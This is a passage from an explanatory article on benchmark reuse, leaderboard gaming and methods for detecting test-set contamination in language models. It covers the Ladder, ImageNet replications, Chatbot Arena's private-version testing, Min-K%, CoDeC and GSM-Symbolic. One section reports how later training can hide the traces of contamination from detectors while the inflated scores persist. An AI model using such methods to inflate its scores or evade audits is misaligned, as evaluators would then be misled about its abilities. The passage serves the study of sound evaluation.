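The Ladder did much better in simulations than its guarantee. On 4,000 items, even an attack adapted to it produced no more bias than the best of *k* random guesses. Each new best score makes the next improvement less likely, so an attacker who submits *k* random guesses sees only about log *k* improvements. The simulations used a version that has no fixed margin and updates the score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.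 Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through it, and only a few places in the top ten changed.

Participants with several accounts can get round the Ladder if it tracks each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New tests for old classifiers

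In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary researchers do this kind of damage. They rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Taking new photographs from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions, they collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

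Every classifier scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random error on 10,000 images is about one point, too small to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues divide the rest into an adaptivity gap, caused by reuse of the old test, and a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new images.

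Their main argument against reuse rests on how the models compare with each other. Later models had more opportunity to fit the old test, so if reuse had caused the drop, their lead should have shrunk on the new one. Instead it grew. The new accuracies, in per cent, closely followed two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7
ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed, although the leader on the old test fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first.

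This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could have inflated all the scores equally, which wouldn't change the slope. Kaggle's data provide a cleaner test, because Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test set into two parts. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part determine the winner. Both parts normally come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty can't be mistaken for overfitting.

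Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, focusing on 34 that used plain accuracy. The two scores agreed well in nearly all of these 34, and the five largest discrepancies came from competitions with very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest competitions, the scores differed by about one point at most.

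One of the four, on speech recognition, received 24,263 submissions for a public set of 3,171 items. If the items had been yes/no questions, a single attacker submitting that many random lists of answers could have scored nearly 99%. But the best real submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

Finer statistical tests did find more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against it. Kaggle participants also have a good reason to avoid overfitting because the prize depends only on the private score, whereas a developer who advertises a benchmark score faces no such final check.

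### Reuse or harder images?

If reuse didn't cause the 11-point drop on ImageNet, the new images must have been harder. Recht and colleagues tested this by varying how they chose the images. They had paid at least ten online workers per candidate image to judge whether it showed the intended object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. The three versions of the new test below contain only correctly labelled images.

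| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed the scores by 14 points. But scores dropped most on the version that matched the old test most closely, even though its images were on average no harder by this measure. Reuse of the old test therefore remained a possible explanation.

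*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces much of the puzzle to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers judging each image, some poor images get high marks by luck, which is another case of the winner's curse. Suppose that 80% of all workers would accept each good image in a pool, 50% would accept each poor one, and there are three poor images for every good one. Among the images that get exactly eight votes out of ten, about 30% are poor, and the average true acceptance rate is 0.71 instead of 0.80. The old test's images had already been through one round of selection, whereas the new ones came from a raw pool with more poor candidates, so matching the observed frequencies made the new test harder.

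After correcting for this bias, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* estimates the gap at 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. Harder images therefore explain most of the drop. If the correction is sound, reuse of the test set explains a few points at most, and other differences between the two sets may explain some of those.

### Why the worst case didn't happen

The majority-vote attack works only if someone deliberately combines hundreds of useless submissions, but researchers mostly try to build better systems. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers also follow the Ladder without meaning to. If they pay attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, they get far less information than the full list of scores contains.

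*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, which lets a test set be reused more times before it is overfitted. Trying another similar model adds little chance of a high score by luck. Accuracy can still improve, because two models that agree on 85% of items can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

Tests with many possible answers are also harder to attack. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that with *m* classes, the worst-case bias shrinks by a factor of roughly √*m*, as long as there are few queries compared with items. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so its score reveals little about any one answer.

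Recht and colleagues found little evidence favouring any of these explanations over the others. A more recent approach measures the information in the finished system directly. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed asking how many bits it would take to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If a short description is enough, the model can't have absorbed much about the individual test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) builds on this proposal and applies it to AI agents that do machine-learning research and can run far more trials than people.

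The Ladder explanation is weaker for current leaderboards, which often report several scores per model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers a leaderboard that tracks the best model for every possible weighting of its criteria. In every round, a new submission can lead under some weighting, so each round reveals something about the test items even though the board reports only new best scores. In controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, this information was enough to inflate the best score and put the wrong model first.

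### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, has no reference answers to keep secret. Visitors write a question, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best one still benefits from luck, like the team with 20 systems.

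Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

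Arena, as the operators now call themselves, correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But this random variation supports Singh and colleagues' argument, since a developer who can keep the better of two such ratings gains about 6 points from luck alone.

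The two sides disagree far more about the total effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but also one of about 50 points for 20. Arena objects that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 versions lies 2.25 standard errors above the average, which gives a boost of 14 points.

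Any further gain comes from real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 38 points apart. Arena regards finding the better version as a useful service. If visitors do prefer that version, its higher rating is accurate, but a rival who could enter only one version had no such choice.

Unlike a fixed test, Arena keeps collecting votes, which gradually shrink the boost from a lucky score. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. After those votes, a boost of 11 points would still be about 7 if the 3,000 earlier votes stay in the average. Singh and colleagues want a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three versions at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its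 own models on the leaderboard. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. The programmer Simon Willison found Arena's first reply disappointing because it did not address the selection of the best score.

Developers who test private versions of a model on Arena also collect visitors' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

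### Why rankings survive

Moritz Hardt worked on both the Ladder and the reusable holdout. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, his book on benchmarks concludes from this history that absolute scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but rankings do so surprisingly well. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) supports this with a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When the main model designs of the ImageNet years were trained from scratch on this dataset, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

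A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how this can happen. Give each classifier a skill *s* and each image a difficulty, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(*s* − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. For example, if a harder test lowers one classifier's score from 80% to 70.6%, it lowers another's from 70% to 58.9%. The gap widens from 10 points to 11.7, much as it did on the new ImageNet test. This slightly weakens the argument from the slopes, because harder images could widen the gaps enough to hide a small amount of overfitting by later models.

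This account fits language models less well, since their developers train them on different data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks for similar skills often rank the same models differently. The rankings agree much better if every model first gets the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning, but the results then describe a model's potential after training, which may differ from its performance as released.

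## How can one tell whether a score rests on memory?

Some contamination detectors need a model's training data, some need the probabilities it gives to tokens, and a few need only its text output. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data, so most research is on detectors that don't need it.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for strings that also appear in the test. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that only this method identifies the leaked documents. The results depend on how long a string must be to count as a match. Analyses of GPT-3's training data and of C4, a large collection of web text, used different lengths, so their figures aren't comparable.

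Searching the training data for test items misses reworded copies, as the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data showed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test items.

The makers of a test can also add a canary string, a long random string that occurs nowhere else, to its files. A developer who finds the string in the training data knows that the file is there too. The makers have to add the string before they publish the test, and developers can't use it to detect questions that someone copied without it.

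### Looking for surprising words

A model gives high probabilities to the tokens of a text it has memorised, but also to those of simple or formulaic text that wasn't in its training data. Min-K%, a detector from Shi and colleagues (2024), therefore uses only the probabilities of the least likely tokens, since a text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words with low probabilities.

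Suppose a question has 20 tokens and the tester examines the 10% with the lowest probabilities, which is two tokens. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the average of their natural logarithms is −5.8. If it gave them 0.05 and 0.2, the average is −2.3, which is more suggestive of memorisation. The tester flags the question if the average is above a chosen threshold.

Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation, and the measure doesn't depend on the threshold. Braun reports that Duan and colleagues (2024) tested likelihood tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and found that they did barely better than chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same collection.

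Better published results can be misleading. Das and colleagues built a classifier that never queried the model, yet it reached a high AUROC on several standard tests of detectors. The "seen" texts in those tests were older than the "unseen" ones, so the classifier could separate them by topic and style alone.

### The order test

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2024), Oren and colleagues shuffle the test itself, so they don't need a separate set of unseen texts. If the items are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. A model that has memorised the file will assign each item a higher probability when it follows the same item as in the file.

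Suppose a file has four items, which can be arranged in 24 orders. For each order, the tester joins the items into one text and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. The published order scores −200.0, and the best of the other 23 scores −203.1. With a clean model, each order is equally likely to score highest, so the published order would do so with probability 1/24, which gives a p-value of 4.2%. If two other orders had scored higher than the published one, the p-value would be 3/24, or 12.5%.

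A file with three items has only six possible orders, so its p-value can never fall below 1/6, or about 17%. Real tests have far too many orders to try every one, so the tester compares the published order with a random sample. If the published order ranks above all 99 random shuffles in a sample, the p-value is 1/100.

This test has the advantage that its false-positive rate is known in advance. A tester who flags p-values of 5% or less will flag at most 5% of clean models, whatever probabilities they assign. This holds only if the published order is arbitrary, because a clean model might well assign a higher probability to a file sorted by topic or difficulty than to a shuffled one.

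The test detects a leak only if the items leaked together in their published order. Braun lists paraphrases, files with a different layout and items that leaked one at a time as cases it misses. Suppose A, B, C and D each leaked on a separate web page and the model has memorised all four. Every order might then score about −20 instead of −200, but the test would miss the leak because the published order would score no better than the others.

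### Confidence with and without other items

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a detector called CoDeC. It measures the average log-probability a model gives an item's tokens, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the extra item usually raises the log-probability because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall. The contamination score is the share of items whose log-probability falls, so a fall on 300 of 500 items gives 60%.

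CoDeC separated whole datasets that models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. But the unseen datasets were also newer than the models' training data and came from other sources, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of training on a dataset. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning.

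Fine-tuning a model on MMLU questions also raised the CoDeC score for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. CoDeC therefore responds to familiarity with a type of text, and its designers accept that a high score doesn't prove that a particular dataset was in the training data.

### Finishing the question

If a tester can't see a model's probabilities, they can give it the first part of a question and ask for the rest. A capable model may guess roughly what a mathematics problem will ask, but it is unlikely to produce the exact wording and numbers unless it has seen them. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that a Qwen model could complete truncated questions from MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, but not questions from newer tests.

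The failure on newer questions makes this good evidence of memorisation, since skill at writing mathematics problems would have helped with both older and newer questions. This evidence doesn't show how much of the model's MATH-500 score came from memory, because a model can memorise a question without its answer, and it may be able to solve the problem anyway.

A model's failure to complete the questions proves much less than success does. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried Wu and colleagues' detector on four reasoning models they had deliberately trained on test items. Its average AUROC was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is chance.

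### Detectors marked against known answers

Like other checkers, a detector can make errors, and testers can measure them on models whose training data is public. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, did this for CoDeC and two versions of dataset inference, a method that adds up weak signals over many texts. LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood measures to test whether a suspect set is more familiar to the model than a reference set it wasn't trained on. When no such reference set is available, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a second language model to write one.

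The table shows how many splits each detector flagged in the simplest experiment, which used four Pythia models and four parts of the Pile. For each part, the detectors had to flag the training split but not the held-out split, using only 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark.

| Detector | Training splits flagged | Held-out splits flagged | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.75 |
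| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | −0.25 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so its verdicts could not show which split a model had trained on. The post-hoc method did worse than guessing, with 12 of 32 verdicts correct, because 2,000 texts were too few to train a text generator whose output was hard to tell from real texts. With a generator trained on nearly all the data, the method got 23 of 32 right.

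LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the two splits of the Pile closely resemble each other, but the splits of a benchmark often differ. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2, the method correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP (a reading test), though OLMo 2 hadn't trained on either. It had probably detected a difference in style or difficulty between the splits.

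Across all the experiments, which covered 25 models, 201 of CoDeC's 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Judging by the splits in the paper's tables, a detector that always answered "not trained on this" would have got about 220 right. This comparison is slightly unfair to CoDeC because its inconclusive results count as wrong.

The misses also weaken the conclusions about commercial models. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training questions, and it had lower CoDeC scores than other families. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably didn't train it on those questions. But the same method missed the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam, in all seven medical models they tested.

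### Reasoning models that hide the evidence

Wang and colleagues studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They split the questions of six mathematics and science benchmarks in half. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning data plus one half of the questions, with solutions from a stronger model. The resulting model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone.

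They then trained the contaminated model further on clean questions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that a checker accepts. The table shows how well four detectors distinguished the leaked half of the questions from the other half.

| Detector | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (compares the model with a reference model) | 89.1% | 80.1% |
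| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% (looks at the most likely tokens) | 69.8% | 52.4% |

The last three were close to chance after a longer run of 156 training steps, but the inflated score largely persisted. After clean GRPO, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and the clean model 40.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean model that had no GRPO.

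Wang and colleagues trace the result to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. GRPO lowered the loss detector's AUROC by 14 points with clipping and by only 2 without it. They argue that clipping lets the model gain more confidence on unseen questions, where it has more room to improve, until these look as familiar as the leaked ones. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, since further fine-tuning on clean data left the evidence in place.

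Contamination at the end of training left even less evidence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models only on leaked questions with worked reasoning, which raised their average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points. LiRA's AUROC was between 52% and 66%, and most other detectors were closer to 50%. The models had become more confident by a similar amount on both halves of each benchmark, so comparing the halves revealed little.

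Some of the individual figures are noisy. Two of the benchmarks have 30 questions each, 15 leaked and 15 unseen, so chance alone moves the AUROC by about 11 points. The averages over six benchmarks and several models are steadier.

### Probes and repaired scores

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, might show what it has memorised even when its outputs no longer do. A simple classifier called a probe is trained on these numbers to tell suspect items from reference items, but it can also use any difference in wording between the two groups.

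Braun tries to remove this effect by splitting the reference items into two groups that differ in wording. Since the model has seen neither group, memory can't explain any pattern that separates them, and Braun subtracts that pattern from the result for the suspect items. In simulations with clean models, this cut the false-positive rate from as much as 72% to 5%. On real models, the correction varied more from one random split to the next than the test result varied by chance. Allowing for this raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The probe also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

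Another approach is to leave the leaked items in the test and try to suppress memorised answers as the model writes. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether this recovers a model's clean performance. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, which raised its average score by 32 points over a clean version. A method called LNE-blocking reduced the difference to 2.4 points, which seems to undo almost all of the contamination's effect.

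The researchers then sampled 50 answers to each question and compared the two models' success rates question by question. The average difference was still 19 points, down from 38 without the method. Some questions remained too easy for the model and others had become too hard, and these errors cancelled out in the average score. When every level of difficulty had equal weight, the method reduced the difference only from 33 points to 29. Sampling noise accounts for only about 4 points. Hou and colleagues propose another method, RailCap, which brought the equally weighted difference down to 19 points, so it doesn't restore the clean model either.

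### Can a detector clear a model?

A positive result from a detection method can be mistaken, as the false alarms on MMLU and DROP show, although a common view holds that detection is inconclusive only when it finds nothing. A correct positive shows that the model has seen the items, but the experiments with copies of MATH showed that this needn't raise its score. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' performance on benchmark tasks and matched public tasks, and acknowledges that a difference wouldn't identify training contamination as the cause. The differences it found were positive but inconclusive, and its strict comparisons remained unresolved because the checker failed validation.

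Whether a negative result means anything depends on what the detector could have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate this from the detector's efficacy *e*, the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. For a test with *m* items and a large set of unseen items for comparison, the smallest leaked share that the detector will find 80% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%, is about

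2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

In a small model that had seen exact copies of test items four times each, the difference was about 1.0 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a test of 1,000 items would reveal a leak of 8% or more, while a test of 30 items would reveal only a leak of 45% or more. For paraphrases the difference was 0.7, so the smallest leak that a 1,000-item test would reveal rises to 11%. For answers without their questions the difference was about zero, so even a very long test would not reveal this kind of leak.

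The formula also implies that methods with weak results on reasoning models can still detect a leaked benchmark. An AUROC of 55% corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.18 if the scores follow normal curves of equal width. That is too low to judge single questions, but if the whole benchmark had leaked, about 200 questions would be enough to detect it, given a large set of matched unseen questions.

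A negative result can therefore be evidence against a large leak of a stated kind, though the test would still miss a leak at the calculated limit one time in five. In practice the formula is too optimistic for small tests. Shihab and colleagues used it to plan nine audits that should each have found the leak 80% of the time, but the actual rates were between 1% and 74%. Simulating the whole test in advance worked better. It gave rates of 79% to 92% in eight cases and produced no plan for the ninth.

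They also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the leaked share, which needs fewer assumptions. With 512 items, this limit was zero every time, even for sets that contained items the model had seen. Certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would take between about 3,500 and 79,000 items.

All these calculations need examples that the model is known to have seen and matched examples that it hasn't. Outsiders generally have neither for a closed model. And if a leak leaves no observable trace in the outputs, no statistical test will find it. Angulo and colleagues therefore want score reports to state what is known about contamination. They would accept "unknown" as an answer, and think it is often the truthful one for closed models.

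## What do generated variants of a test show?

A tester who can't tell whether a model has seen an item can change the item and see whether the model still solves it. The changed item is called a variant. For example, the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH solved almost none of its problems when the wording or the numbers changed.

### Four ways to change a problem

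In one GSM8K item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so the answer is 6 cookies each. The table shows one variant of this item for each main kind.

| What changes | Variant | Right answer | Would a memorised "6" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sixteen friends split the cookies from Beth's four trays evenly. Each tray held 24. How many does each friend get? | 6 | Yes |
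| Numbers | Beth bakes five batches of three dozen cookies and shares them equally among 12 people. How many does each person get? | 15 | No |
| An irrelevant fact | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, five of them slightly smaller than the rest, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? | 6 | Yes |
| Structure | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies for 8 adults and 8 children. Each adult gets twice as many as each child. How many does each child get? | 4 | No |

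If a model solves the original but fails the reworded version, its success depended on the original wording. It may have memorised the text, or it may handle unusual phrasing badly. Passing the reworded version proves little, because a model that recognises the problem can still give the memorised answer.

Changing the numbers in a problem is a better test of memorised answers. Suppose the original answer is 6 and the new numbers make it 15. A model that still answers 6 has very probably recalled the original, while any other wrong answer could be an arithmetic slip. A model that answers 15 hasn't recited an answer, though it may have learned the method from a nearly identical problem.

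Adding the irrelevant fact doesn't test for a memorised answer, because the correct answer is still 6. A model that fails here has used the five smaller cookies in its calculation. Either it turns every number in the question into an operation, or it infers that the smaller cookies matter because the question mentions them.

In the last variant, dividing 96 by 16 still gives 6, but 6 is now the wrong answer. A model that answers 6 has probably applied the familiar method without noticing the change. But the variant is also harder than Beth's item, so even a model that had never seen her item would get the variant wrong more often.

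### How a template generator works

Writing variants by hand is slow, so testers turn an item into a template and let a program fill it in. For Beth's item, the variables would be the number of batches, the cookies per batch and the number of people, each with a permitted range. The program multiplies the first two and divides by the third. It also has to reject combinations that don't divide evenly, since five batches of 36 shared among 16 people would give each person 11.25 cookies. (The same kind of controlled rewriting, applied to answers, produces test cases for checkers.)

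*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrote items from MATH in this way. One item asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly arranged. The answer is 5/7. The generator builds a random string of 6 to 16 letters with two E's and computes the answer as (*n* − 2)/*n*, where *n* is the number of letters, so the answer for a 12-letter string is 5/6. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three variants.

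Another generator printed in the paper is faulty. In the original item, one spinner has four numbers and another has five, all single digits, and the task is to find the probability that the product of two spins is a two-digit even number. The generator can add up to five numbers to the first spinner, but the number of sections given in the question stays at four. Some of the numbers can also have five digits. GPT-4 answered all three variants with "no solution", the reply it had been instructed to give when it didn't know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its correct answer to the original was spurious, but the variants may have been contradictory or much more laborious than the original.

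Checks can catch some of these faults. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from GSM8K items. They confirmed that each item's original numbers met its template's conditions and led to the original answer, and they read ten random variants per template. After testing their models, they reread every variant that fewer than two models had solved.

### An early result from MATH

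Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH items, enough to cover every item that any of their models had solved, and generated three sets of variants. They counted an item as solved only if the model got the original and all three variants right. GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the originals but only 10.82% under this stricter rule. The researchers call the relative loss, 58.35% for GPT-4, the "reasoning gap". The other models had larger gaps, up to 80.31%. Nearly half of the items that GPT-4 passed couldn't be varied, so on those it had only solved the same question again.

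The rule can only lower a score, because it gives no credit for items where the model fails the original but solves the variants. It also penalises ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves any version of any problem 80% of the time. It scores 80% on the originals and 0.8⁴, or 41%, under the rule, which is a relative drop of 49%.

However, a gap caused by this kind of bad luck would start at 20% with one set of variants and grow with each further set. Srivastava and colleagues found that one set already produced nearly the whole gap. Most of the failures were therefore consistent, so either the models had memorised the originals or the variants were harder. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a few variants contained numbers with more than ten digits, and that their checker rejected correct but unevaluated answers such as "C(21,7)".

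### Is the drop larger than chance?

A fairer comparison pairs each original with its variant and counts both the pairs where the model solves only the original and the pairs where it solves only the variant. Suppose a tester makes one variant of each of 100 items, and two models each solve 87 originals and 79 variants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves both | 74 | 78 |
| Solves only the original | 13 | 9 |
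| Solves only the variant | 5 | 1 |
| Solves neither | 8 | 12 |

McNemar's test uses only the items where the two results differ. If the variants are equally difficult and the model hasn't memorised the originals, each of these items is equally likely to fall in either row. A split at least as uneven as model A's 13 to 5 would then occur by chance 9.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as model B's 9 to 1 would occur 2.1% of the time. Both models lost eight points, but only model B's loss is significant at the usual 5% level.

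Angulo and colleagues want testers to choose the kinds of change before they score anything. Otherwise a tester could try ten kinds and report only the one with the largest drop in score. Angulo and colleagues treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that a model relies on familiar patterns.

One variant per item can't show how much a model's results vary between versions of the same problem. Success on the original is unusual if the model solves only 3 of 50 variants, but means very little if it solves 25. The 50 variants can't be counted as 50 independent original-variant pairs, because they all share one original.

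### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K items by changing the names and numbers. This gave them 50 versions of the same 100-item test. The table shows results for five of the 25 models they tested, and also gives the drop in accuracy in standard deviations.

| Model | Score on the originals | Average over 50 versions | Standard deviation between versions | Drop in standard deviations |
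|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 points | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 0.1 |

If the original test were one more variant, its score would fall within about two standard deviations of the variants' average 95% of the time. By this measure, something other than chance lowered the scores of Phi-2 and the Mistral model. The drops for Phi-3.5-mini and OpenAI's o1-preview could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's score didn't drop. Some other rows of the published results look doubtful. The base and chat versions of Gemma-7b have the same average on the variants, 25.6%, although they solved 50% and 33% of the originals, so one of the averages is probably a copying error.

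Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most of their models because they treated the score on the original items as exact and tested whether the average over the 50 versions differed from it. For Phi-3.5-mini, that average has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so a drop of 5.9 points looks highly significant. But the original score comes from only 100 items and is uncertain by about 3.4 points. Generating more variants doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since each item still has only one original.

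Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They also disagreed with Mirzadeh and colleagues that the variation in scores between versions was surprising. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst versions were about 15 points apart, which is a typical range for 50 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

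In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in names, so any variation in its results counts against it. Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of items it had solved. That is good evidence of inconsistency, but a model that had never seen GSM8K could be just as inconsistent.

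### Were the new numbers harder?

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the questions, the models' original scores were near the middle of the range for the new versions. Scores fell more when they changed the numbers, which could mean that the models had memorised the original answers or that the new arithmetic was harder.

The one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print in full suggests that the arithmetic did get harder. The original item has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a total of 62 toys, and asks for the number of bouncy balls, which is 14. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the program could never generate the original item. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used this to estimate how often each would get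 all three steps right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimates were 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones, a difference nearly as large as its drop on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, they were 98.2% and 99.0%. They had only one template, so the close match for Phi-3.5-mini may be a coincidence.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) examined the whole dataset and confirmed that its numbers are larger than those in the originals. It defined an item's load as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The toy item has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1. A variant with 60 blocks, 40 animals, 50 rings and 300 toys has a load of 7.6.

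They then ran 20 of the original open models again and fitted a statistical model to each one's results. It lets every template have its own difficulty and estimates how much being a variant changes the odds of a right answer:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + template's difficulty + β × variant + γ × load,

where "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. They fitted it first without the load and then with it. To find the uncertainty, they refitted it on 2,000 random resamples of the templates, always keeping a template's variants together.

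Without the load, eight of the 20 models had a significant change, but the variant effect was no longer significant in four of them once the load was included. Długosz and colleagues also tried four other ways of presenting the worked examples in the prompt, and five of the eight models showed no significant effect with any of them. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the sums itself, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they could find no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

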